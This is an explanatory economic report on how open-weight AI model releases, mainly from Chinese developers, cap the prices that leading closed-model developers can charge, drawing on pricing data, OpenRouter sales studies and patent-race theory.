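# Open-weight AI releases that deny rivals monopoly profits, and how leaders respond

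## Open weights, leaders and trailing developers

A large language model turns a request into text or computer code by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software feeds the model enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing hardware can run the model.

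In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a model open weight if anyone can download, run and modify its parameters. A closed model's parameters stay private, so people can use it only through interfaces the developer controls, such as chat apps. Businesses more often use an API, which lets their own software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. They usually pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

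An open-weight model is rarely fully open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code to itself. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. License terms vary too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT license, which allows almost any use, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Its Chinese competitor Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under tighter terms than its predecessor, K2, as the software analyst firm RedMonk notes in *How to Think About Open Weight Models*.

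In arguments about AI competition, the leader is the developer or country with the most capable models at a given time. A trailing developer is one whose best model is less capable than the leader's. As of December 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead with closed models, while the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that trail them.

### Costly to train, cheap to copy

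Building a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can do at the time, takes thousands of specialized chips, months of work and a large, expensive staff. That expense is the obvious objection to publishing the model. RedMonk quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying at a conference in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." About a year later, on December 1, 2026, Amazon published the weights of its own model, Ergo.

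Copying an open model's weights costs no more than a download, so whoever runs the model pays only for the chips and electricity used to produce each token. Few customers run large models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer. Hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together download the weights, run the model in data centers and sell access by the token. They have no training costs to recover, and because several of them can offer the same model, competition pushes its price toward the cost of running it.

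The developer is usually the only seller for a short period before it publishes the weights. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, its current flagship, on October 23, 2026, and promised to publish the weights by November 4 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It then published them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). RedMonk puts the typical delay for Chinese models at 10 to 14 days and finds that American developers often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all.

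A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once copies are in circulation. AISI raises this as a safety problem, because the model may be dangerous, but it also matters commercially. A developer that regrets an open release can keep its next model closed, but the released model will still compete with everyone's products, including the developer's own.

### Monopoly rent and rent denial

Monopoly rent is the profit above a normal return that a seller earns because buyers have no close substitute. An open model reduces it. To use invented figures, suppose a leader spends $2 billion training a model, including a normal return for its investors. Running the model costs $2 per million tokens, and customers buy a billion batches of a million tokens each over its commercial life. With nothing comparable on the market, the leader charges $10 a batch. It takes in $8 billion beyond its running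 costs, of which $2 billion covers training and $6 billion is monopoly rent.

Now a trailing developer publishes a somewhat weaker model, and hosting companies sell it for $2.50 a batch. If customers think the leader's better quality is worth $2.50 more, the leader can charge at most $5. It takes in $3 billion beyond running costs, and its rent falls to $1 billion. If customers think the better quality is worth only $1 more, the leader can charge at most $3.50, takes in $1.5 billion beyond running costs, and never recovers its training costs. The example holds sales constant, although lower prices would bring in some new use. Even so, the leader's rent depends heavily on how much better its model is and how much customers value the difference.

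Today's leaders have yet to earn much of this rent. RedMonk argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now subsidize use, and that to justify valuations near $1 trillion they would have to keep growing while charging enough to make a profit. An open release can therefore make investors doubt that a leader will ever earn monopoly profits, which hurts the leader even if it has never earned any.

Rent denial means releasing a model openly with the intent of reducing a rival's monopoly rent. People who discuss open models often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a release lowers a rival's profit, that the developer intended this, and that the release changes how fast the rival develops its next models.

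Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and makes its money from chips. RedMonk argues that it wants to sell as much hardware as possible, so any harm to OpenAI's margins would be a side effect. Chinese developers may also have had ordinary commercial reasons. The AI newsletter Interconnects, in *Kimi K3*, says they first turned to open release because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. A release can alarm investors well before it takes any customers. Nvidia lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value in January 2025 after DeepSeek's releases. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say of DeepSeek's R1 model that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely too strong, but a fall in share price is not good evidence of lost sales. But Cloutier and colleagues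 consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annualized revenue of more than $65 billion.

### Timeline

Companies published model weights long before there was much money in keeping them private, and OpenAI eventually released GPT-2's in 2019. The events below matter most for denying rivals monopoly profits.

- February 2023: Meta offers the weights of its first Llama model to researchers, and in July it opens Llama 2 to most commercial users.
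- September 2023: The French company Mistral publishes its first model, Mistral 7B, and follows it in December with the larger Mixtral.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes as the first really capable open reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.
- August 5, 2025: OpenAI publishes gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2.
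- April 8, 2026: Meta, until then the best-known American publisher of open weights, releases Muse Spark as a closed model.
- July 16, 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3 and sets July 27 as the date for publishing its weights.
- December 3, 2026: DeepSeek posts a policy that makes open release of its most capable models conditional on a safety analysis, and the document is gone from its website the next day, according to the Chinese news outlet Guancha in 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

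### How far open models trail

The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the next developer, measured in test scores or time. For open models, it is usually measured as the time since a closed model first performed as well as the best open model does today.

The newest general estimate puts the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The top closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

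This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. By the same method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, so the lag at release has not narrowed steadily.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI keeps its own general index and publishes the results on its page *Open-weight models*. Its researcher Alexander Barry separately estimated the lag in hacking and related skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared one DeepSeek model with the leading American models across five subjects.

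| Source | What the tests cover | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | Trend across open models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
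| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber skills | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

The spread comes partly from testing different models at different times and partly from the subject tested. At its launch, Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index, behind only the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later, British and American government testers gave it 41 real software flaws to exploit (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since done better. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a closed model from June on new simulated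 networks, and AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had "broadly held".

Estimates of the gap also depend on whether the tests are public or private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests can overstate it. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is. None of these estimates counts the leading companies' unreleased models, which could make the true gap wider.

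The lag is roughly three months on a broad public index and four to eight months on most of the other tests. Before Kimi K3, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

The leader's profits depend on whether customers need the extra capability. RedMonk argues that the important threshold is "good enough", and that open models crossed it by summer 2026, when they matched the closed models that had made AI coding agents broadly useful in November 2025. Mozilla similarly finds that closed models keep an advantage on tasks that would take a person eight to 12 hours, but that either kind is adequate for shorter tasks. In terms of the earlier example, many customers may already be closer to paying $1 than $2.50 for the difference.

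### The central question

If open models take profit from the leader, it is not obvious how the leader will respond. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" after Kimi K3 appeared. Interconnects agrees that a trailing developer slows the whole frontier by giving its model away, because the leading companies have less profit to put into future models and investors who expect lower profits will supply less capital.

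An open-weight release could also push the leader to move faster. It competes away profit only on what the open model can already do, and customers who need more still have to pay the leader. The leader's remaining profit therefore comes from being ahead, which gives it a reason to get further ahead sooner. Because the release could leave the leader with less money to spend but more to gain by spending it, the net effect has to be settled by evidence.

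A leader that loses profit to open models could race less, race harder, or compete in some other way. It has four possible responses. It can cut its prices. It can release open models of its own, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It can seek government action against its rivals' models, and in late July 2026 the White House floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Or it can develop faster and try to keep selling capabilities that no open model yet offers.

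## How a free model limits what a leader can charge

Once a model's weights are public, competing hosts push its price toward the cost of running it. The hosts do not have to write the software themselves. For example, Moonshot recommends three programs for running Kimi K3, including the free vLLM and SGLang, according to SemiAnalysis. The leader can then charge at most the hosts' price plus whatever extra buyers will pay for better results.

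### How far hosts push the price down

Prices for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), show some of this competition. LLM Stats' *GLM-5.2* lists two hosts, FriendliAI and Novita, at $1.40 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $4.40 per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Cloudflare charges the same. Doubleword's *GLM-5.2* lists prices about a third lower, at $0.93 and $3.00, and half that for customers who can wait for their results.

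Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, compared developers' own prices with those of outside hosts for 43 open-weight models. The developer charged more than the cheapest host 86 percent of the time, and in the median case charged 3.7 times as much. The cheapest host typically undercut Alibaba by 83 percent and Mistral by 66 percent, but Moonshot by only 19 percent and DeepSeek by 10 percent. Hosts therefore undercut a developer by more when its price is further above cost.

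Competition among hosts is also weaker than the theory assumes. Zhang and colleagues found that the median model had only two hosts and that prices for the same weights commonly differed about threefold.

### An example with July 2026 prices

ChinaTechNews' *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) put that month's price for a million output tokens at $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The table adds input prices and the cost of a job with three million input and one million output tokens. The job costs assume every model needs the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true.

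| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $80.00 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $24.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $8.60 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.435 | $0.87 | $2.18 |

The reported prices are correct. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 and $50, and *Kimi K3 Pricing Explained* (2026), Moonshot's price page, lists $3 and $15. The GLM-5.2 figure matches what three hosts charge. For V4-Pro, TechNode found $0.435 and $0.87 in DeepSeek's documentation entry for the version dated August 13.

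But DeepSeek's price did not last. Zhang and colleagues record that the company cut V4-Pro's list price by three quarters at the start of June and raised it more than threefold at the end of August. That increase would bring it to about the $1.32 and $3.96 listed in Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, and at those listed prices the job costs $7.92. The July price was closer to a promotion than to a lasting limit on anyone else's prices. The lasting limit is the price at which outside hosts can sell the model, because they can keep selling it whatever DeepSeek charges.

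How much more than $24 can Anthropic charge for the job, if the buyer's best alternative is Kimi K3? That depends on what a failure costs. Suppose, with invented failure rates, that Fable fails at one such job in ten and Kimi K3 at two in ten. Fable then prevents one failure in every ten jobs. If a failure costs the buyer $1,000 in an engineer's time, Fable's advantage is worth $100 a job, and the buyer would pay up to $124. Anthropic can keep its price of $80. If a failure costs only $200, the advantage is worth $20 and the ceiling is $44. Anthropic then has to cut its price almost in half or lose the job. In general:

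highest price the leader can charge = open model's price + (difference in failure rates × cost of a failure)

A better open model lowers the maximum price a leader can charge by narrowing the gap between the two models' failure rates, even if hosts charge no less for it than for the previous open model.

### Routing leaves the leader with the hard tasks

Most companies have some jobs where failure is expensive and many where it is not. They can send each task to the cheapest model that will do it well enough, a practice called routing. Suppose a company runs 100 jobs a month on Fable for $8,000. It moves 80 easy ones to GLM-5.2 for $688 and leaves 20 hard ones with Fable for $1,600. Anthropic loses 80 percent of its revenue from this customer without changing its price. Keeping that price may be the right choice, since the remaining customers and tasks are the ones that most need the better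 model.

ChinaTechNews described several companies that use the leaders' models for only part of a job. Telnyx, which builds infrastructure for AI agents, uses Fable to plan the work, open-weight models to carry it out and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to review the results. Its chief executive said that running the agents on Anthropic's model alone and paying by use would have cost about $100,000 a day. The legal software company Harvey trained GLM-5.2 further and lets it call on Fable 5 when a task looks hard. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, priced building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone, and at $1,339 with the work split between its own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

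An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries. Even if they do, the other 5 percent could be worth a great deal. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reports that eight of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August, measured in tokens, were Chinese, but that Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task.

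Leaders also try to keep the easy work by selling cheaper models themselves, so a customer who gives up the most expensive model may not switch to an open one. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests using Sol to plan a coding task and the much cheaper Luna to carry it out. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, for most everyday work. Customers were already choosing this way in July. In figures Willison quotes from the payments company Ramp, Fable 5 accounted for 8 percent of spending on Anthropic's models and the cheaper Opus 4.8 for 28 percent.

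### What happened to sales on OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to models from nearly every major developer, and a buyer can switch models by changing one piece of text in its software. Zhang and colleagues used the site to measure how quickly models lose their earning power. They reconstructed its weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026, mostly from archived copies of its public rankings, and matched them with prices, release dates and test scores from Artificial Analysis. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers.

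A version here is one fixed set of weights sold under its own name. It does not get worse with age, so if it loses customers at the same price, the most likely reason is that the alternatives have improved. Zhang and colleagues calculated each version's revenue by multiplying its tokens by its list price, then tracked its share of all paid revenue. They started from the fourth week to exclude the initial adoption period.

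The median frontier version (one in the top tenth for capability when it arrived) lost half its revenue share in the next twelve weeks and three quarters in twenty. After a year it had about 4 percent of its original share. Measured in tokens, the time taken to lose half varied by use. It was nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, while translation showed no decline.

The estimate of who took the lost share uses versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a fixed point of comparison, and assumes that their appeal stayed constant. If these old versions lost share, something else had become more attractive, and sales records showed which products had gained. Newer versions from other developers accounted for 84 percent of the share that frontier versions lost in their first year. The same developer's newer versions accounted for 14 percent, and price changes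 on older models for essentially none. These figures are averages over only 28 versions, and the margin of error on the 84 percent runs from 63 to above 100. If a developer's own models are assumed to be closer substitutes for one another, its newer versions account for about a third of the loss, but rivals' versions still account for the largest part.

List prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks observed. Yet the price of a given level of quality fell 71 percent a year, because each new version offered more capability for the money and buyers moved to it. Even DeepSeek's releases in January 2025 did not set off a general price war. In the eight weeks from January 20, developers and hosts cut the prices of 17 of the 246 paid models then on OpenRouter, and five of those were DeepSeek's. Prices fell by 9 percent on average for the models that had been most expensive relative to DeepSeek's.

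The price ceiling therefore shows up mainly in lost sales and in what leaders offer at the next launch, rather than in their price lists.

The loss of share also overstates the loss of revenue. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less in dollars. OpenRouter grew faster than the leading companies, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the fall would be 67 to 78 percent if OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as theirs. The companies did better than their individual models. Anthropic had the highest revenue of any developer in 106 of the 116 weeks the researchers checked, and it held that position by releasing new models frequently.

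### How much is due to openness

Zhang and colleagues' 84 percent includes OpenAI's models taking share from Anthropic's, because they do not divide the newer rivals into open and closed models. They also tested whether buyers prefer open weights for their own sake. Among models of similar capability, price and speed, open ones sold somewhat better in most versions of the estimate and worse in another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Buyers on OpenRouter seem to choose open models because they are cheap and good enough. However, the test cannot measure how openness affects price, because it compares models with similar prices.

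In an appendix to their paper, Zhang and colleagues estimate what happens when open models catch up. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the frontier and the best open model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations of model capability. When they put a change of about that size into their model of demand, the share of use that goes to an open alternative sold at cost rises from 19 to 39 percent. They also calculated that if every closed developer stopped improving, closed models would lose share to that alternative at 1.09 log points a year, up from 0.53 before the change. This means they would lose about 66 percent of their share in a year, instead of 41 percent.

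For comparison, they estimate the pressure on a frontier version from all its competitors at 2.78 log points a year. On those figures, the open alternative accounts for about a fifth of the pressure before the change and two fifths after it. The rest could come from any strong rival, open or closed.

This estimate is useful, but the simulation behind it has a serious weakness. It treats the alternative as an open model sold at cost, whereas the corresponding category in the sales records consists of free offers, small models and models without test scores. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's main models count as ordinary rivals. The category's share also fell from 27 percent before May 2025 to 15 percent afterward, while open models were catching up. Openness could contribute much more or much less than the estimate.

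Comparing host prices gives better evidence on this point because it holds the model constant. If Alibaba had kept its weights private, buyers would have had to pay its own price, typically about six times the cheapest host's. For Moonshot and DeepSeek, publishing the weights made much less difference to what buyers paid at the time. It made more difference later, because it limited how far the two companies could raise their prices.

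Zhang and colleagues' demand estimates also allow a rough calculation of the premium a leader can charge. By this calculation, a frontier model in early 2024 could have cost three to 20 times as much as the best open model and still sold as many tokens. With the gap of spring 2026, it could cost only 1.8 to 4.7 times as much. The ranges are wide because the paper's estimates of how strongly buyers react to price vary nearly threefold. In the July example, Fable's price was 3.3 times Kimi K3's.

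### The price cuts of summer 2026

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, and OpenAI cut prices three days later. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, by 80 percent, from $1 and $6 (as Willison quotes from the model's announcement) to $0.20 and $1.20. The mid-range Terra became 20 percent cheaper, at $2 and $12. The July example job had cost $9.00 on Luna, slightly more than on GLM-5.2. After the cut, it cost $1.80, less than on any open model in the table.

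OpenAI at first kept the price of Sol, its most capable model, unchanged. On August 21 it cut that price too, by 20 percent for input and a third for output, as a promotion lasting at least three months (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026)).

Anthropic had planned to raise the price of its mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on September 1. On August 10 it made the lower price permanent, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5*. Sonnet 5's predecessor cost $3 and $15, but Willison points out that Sonnet 5 splits the same text into about 30 percent more tokens. Customers therefore save about 13 percent rather than a third.

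The price of Anthropic's most expensive model fell more slowly. Fable 5.1, released around the start of September, kept the base price of $10 and $50, although Anthropic charged 75 percent less for reusing text the model had already processed (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Its successor, Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40.

Liu attributes the summer's price moves to Chinese competition, but neither company has said so. OpenAI credits efficiency and does not mention open models. It quantifies only two gains, a 20 percent reduction in the cost of serving the model and a 15 percent improvement in generating tokens. Together these would lower costs by about 30 percent, which is easily enough to cover Terra's price cut but too little to cover Luna's. OpenAI may have made other savings, accepted a thinner margin, or set Luna's first price too high.

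Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes cheap Chinese models as adding to the pressure on OpenAI from its fight with Anthropic and customers' growing interest in price. Anthropic gave no reason for cutting its own prices. The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts* notes that the decision came less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so Anthropic may have been responding only to OpenAI.

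The pattern fits the price-ceiling account. OpenAI made its deepest cut on the model that open ones could most easily replace, and both companies kept prices up longest on their best models. But a company that had mainly learned to run small models more cheaply would have set prices in much the same way. Open models probably contributed to the cuts, but nothing published so far shows how much.

Leaders may also be offering discounts that don't show up in list prices. Marty Kausas, who runs the customer support company Pylon, told The Wall Street Journal that one AI vendor, which he did not name, had given Pylon about $1.6 million in free tokens this year, according to ChinaTechNews.

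### Where the ceiling is weaker

Very large models are expensive to host. Running the full version of Kimi K3 takes a cluster of Nvidia chips costing several million dollars, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). A host needs enough steady demand to keep those chips busy, which limits how many can compete. Doubleword charges the same as Moonshot for immediate answers from Kimi K3, and charges less only when customers will wait. In July, ChinaTechNews reported that the main AI services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google did not offer the leading Chinese open models, so companies that buy AI only through those clouds could not switch to them.

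OpenRouter's customers are also unusually free to leave. Zhang and colleagues describe them as the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, yet even they take about five and a half weeks to make half of the shift toward a better option. A large company with a negotiated contract may have spent months checking that a model works safely in its systems, and it would have to repeat much of that work to switch to a model with cheaper tokens. The twelve-week half-life is therefore too short for much of the leaders' corporate business.

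Consumer apps switch models quickly, but this does little to help open rivals. When OpenAI makes a new model the default in ChatGPT, the old version loses its users almost at once, but OpenAI keeps the subscriptions. An open model takes that revenue only if someone builds an app around it that subscribers prefer to ChatGPT.

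## Why a trailing developer gains by giving its model away

A developer that publishes its weights limits its own prices as well as the leader's. Outside hosts can sell the same model, so the developer gives up most of the profit it could have made by keeping the weights private. Even a second-best model can earn some profit when its weights are private, because some customers will accept weaker results for a lower price. Publishing makes commercial sense only if it brings the developer other gains that exceed the lost profit.

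### The release decision as a comparison

There are four possible gains:

- Cheaper complements (C). Two products are complements if people use them together, so that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A chip company, for example, sells more chips when AI models are cheap.
- Wider adoption (A). People who get used to a free model may later pay its developer for support, hosting or a newer model.
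- Outside improvements (I). Researchers and other companies may make the model cheaper to run or build tools for it, and the developer can use their work.
- A weaker rival (R). A leader that earns less has less money to spend on competing with the developer.

If L is the profit lost by publishing, the developer should publish when:

C + A + I + R > L

Each term covers only what the release adds. A company can build its model into its own apps without publishing it, so the value of those apps doesn't count.

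Two hypothetical companies have equally good models that trail the leader's. One earns its money by selling access to its model. The other sells advertising on a social network and has few business customers for AI. Suppose releasing either model openly would destroy $2 billion of profit across the market, including the developer's own, and each dollar a competitor loses is worth five cents to the developer.

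| $ millions | Access seller | Advertising company |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper complements (C) | 0 | 120 |
| Wider adoption (A) | 80 | 20 |
| Outside improvements (I) | 40 | 60 |
| Weaker rival (R) | 85 | 95 |
| Total gain | 205 | 295 |
| Profit lost (L) | 300 | 100 |

The company selling access keeps its model closed, while the advertising company publishes its model. Cheap AI helps the advertising company because small businesses can make more ads, and users can make more posts for those ads to appear next to. The advertising company also runs its model for an enormous number of people, so it saves more when an outsider finds a cheaper way to run it.

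The advertising company would publish even if it gained nothing from hurting the leader, since its other gains come to $200 million. The five cents is also a guess and may be too high for many companies. A developer benefits from a rival's loss only if the rival would have used the money in a way that hurt the developer, for example by starting an advertising business. The leader's other competitors all get the same benefit without giving anything away.

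### Making complements cheap

The software executive Joel Spolsky (2002) gave the best-known account of the first gain in *Strategy Letter V*. He was trying to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software, and his answer was that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements". To commoditize a product is to get many sellers to offer interchangeable versions of it, so that its price falls about as low as it can stay. Customers then have more to spend on the products they use with it. Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, thinks Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

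Spolsky uses the IBM PC as an example of a company that turned other firms' products into commodities and then had the same happen to its own. IBM published detailed documentation of how the PC's parts connected so that other companies could make memory cards and hard drives for it. Those became cheap, which helped sell PCs. But Microsoft had been careful not to give IBM exclusive rights to the operating system. It licensed the same software to hundreds of companies that copied the PC, and the PC became a commodity. Microsoft made money on the operating system while the hardware makers competed away their margins.

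The strategy works only if the company has something else to sell. Spolsky criticized Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, for making both software and hardware into commodities. Sun promoted free software and developed Java, which lets the same program run on any manufacturer's machine. A trailing AI developer that sells only access to its model has a similar problem, because the model is the product it sells, not a complement to that product.

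A lower price may also not be enough to make customers switch, because switching takes work. Spolsky noted that he could move a hard drive from an IBM computer to a Dell and it would work, whereas even free office software had trouble replacing Microsoft Office because people had to relearn how to do things. AI models can be easy or hard to replace, depending on how much testing a customer would have to repeat.

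Spolsky's Netscape example is closer to rent denial. Netscape had given away its web browser from the start, hoping to sell server software, and it later published the browser's code. By then Microsoft's browser was also free, so Netscape could not undercut it. Spolsky suggests that Netscape wanted to prevent a Microsoft monopoly in browsers, which Microsoft could have used to charge more for Windows. He admits that this may give Netscape too much credit and that its managers may simply have gone along with the programmers, though the release could have served that strategy even if nobody at the company had it in mind.

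### Publishing to block a leader's patent

The closest formal theory is about patent races, in which several companies compete to patent the same invention first. A patent office rejects an application if the invention is not new or would have been obvious given the prior art, meaning what is already public. In *Publish or Perish*, Parchomovsky (2000) argued that a company losing such a race might publish its research to prevent the leader from getting a patent. It could then keep using its own results without the leader's permission.

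Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, worked out when this would pay. In their model, two companies do a first stage of research, decide whether to publish what they have, and then do a second stage that may produce a patent. The patent is worth x if nobody publishes and only αx if somebody does, where α is between 0 and 1. After publication, the trailing company also expects to earn v from products that no one can patent any longer. If its chance of coming from behind to win the patent is P, it should publish when:

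v > P(1 − α)x

The right-hand side is the patent value that publication destroys, multiplied by the trailing company's chance of winning the patent. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, publication would cut that to $40 million, and the newly unpatentable products would earn the company $10 million. If the company has a 10 percent chance of winning, publishing gives up $6 million on average, which is less than the $10 million gain, so it should publish. At 30 percent, it would give up $18 million and should not publish. L in the release inequality corresponds to this right-hand side, since a developer with little chance of selling a closed model loses little by publishing it.

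Lichtman and colleagues doubted that this would happen often. American law at the time favored whoever thought of the invention first, and gave that inventor a year to apply after someone else published. Publishing might therefore help the leader finish its application. Publishing was most effective early in the race, before anyone had the complete invention, but at that stage the trailing company might still win, and it would be damaging its own patent. The United States has since moved to a system that favors the first to file, so the legal obstacle is weaker now.

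They also thought the two companies might make a deal in which the trailing company agreed not to publish its article in return for a cheap license. Parchomovsky considered this unlikely, because a leader that paid one company would soon get similar demands from others. His objection seems even stronger for AI, where several developers publish models of similar quality, so paying one of them to stop would achieve little.

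Baker and Mezzetti (2005), in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race*, argue that a trailing company can gain by publishing its findings even if it still hopes to win. Publishing raises the standard an invention must meet to earn a patent, which prolongs the race and gives the company more time to catch up. An open model similarly raises the standard a leader has to beat to keep its prices high.

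The analogy fails on what the leader loses, because a successful publication permanently takes away the leader's legal right to exclude others from the published invention, while publishing weights takes away no rights. The leader can keep its own weights secret, go on selling a better model at a high price, and study the open model for anything helpful to use in its next one. An open release therefore reduces the leader's profit only until the leader has something sufficiently better to sell, so the trailing developer has to keep publishing stronger models to maintain the pressure.

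### Investing so that nobody owns an input

Companies have also paid for research mainly to keep anyone from owning the results. Merges (2004), in *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain*, calls this property-preempting investment. His main example is the drug company Merck. In the 1990s, many companies were applying for patents on short fragments of human genes, and drug developers feared they would need a license for each fragment they worked with. In February 1995, Merck and Washington University in St. Louis began publishing gene sequences in a free database, the Merck Gene Index. It contained more than 800,000 sequences by 1998 and, by one estimate, cost Merck several million dollars. Once a sequence was in the database, a company that isolated it later could not patent it.

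Merck used gene sequences in its research and made its money from drugs, so the database made a complement cheaper. Merck went ahead knowing that its competitors could use the database too. In 1999, ten drug companies shared the cost of a similar project on small genetic variations. They and their partners published 1.8 million variations, and the project cost its members at least $45 million. Merges quotes the legal scholar Rebecca Eisenberg, who pointed out that these companies were more like potential customers of the patent holders than rivals. They wanted to avoid paying high prices later, and a company that uses a lot of AI can have the same reason to support open models.

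IBM's support for Linux, a free operating system, was aimed more directly at one company, Microsoft. Merges reports that IBM spent $1 billion on Linux in 2001. IBM sold consulting, hardware and business software, and Microsoft's control of the PC operating system made it hard for IBM to compete in software that ran on it. Unlike the operating system IBM had earlier tried to sell, Linux did not belong to IBM, so customers could adopt it without worrying that IBM would exploit them once they depended on it.

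The same reassurance may help a trailing AI developer find customers. A company that builds on an open model knows it can move to another host if the developer raises its prices or goes out of business. Losing control over prices is part of L, but it also increases A. The reassurance is probably worth most to a developer that customers have little reason to trust yet.

Merges is skeptical of the patent-race models because they assume that a trailing company knows how far behind it is and can predict what a patent office will consider obvious. AI developers can better judge how far behind they are, because public test scores show roughly where each released model stands.

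### What happened when developers released models

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) tested whether better models are less likely to be open, using 86 of the stronger language models and their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge marked out of 100. Habibi estimated that a model 10 points further ahead of the best open model available at the time was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be opened. Once Habibi accounted for this lead, the score itself made no measurable difference.

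The inequality predicts this, because a closed model earns more when the best free alternative is worse. It also implies that one open release can lead to others. If a developer publishes a strong model, other trailing developers can expect to earn less from keeping theirs closed, so they have less to lose by publishing too.

For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely than others to open a given model. But Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 points more likely to do so than other for-profit developers, perhaps because they have many products that benefit when AI improves.

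These are correlations, and some of the test scores are estimates. The study also measures a model's lead over open competitors, not its distance from the leader. A developer can be well ahead of every open model and still trail the best closed one, so the result supports only part of the claim that developers close their models as they catch up.

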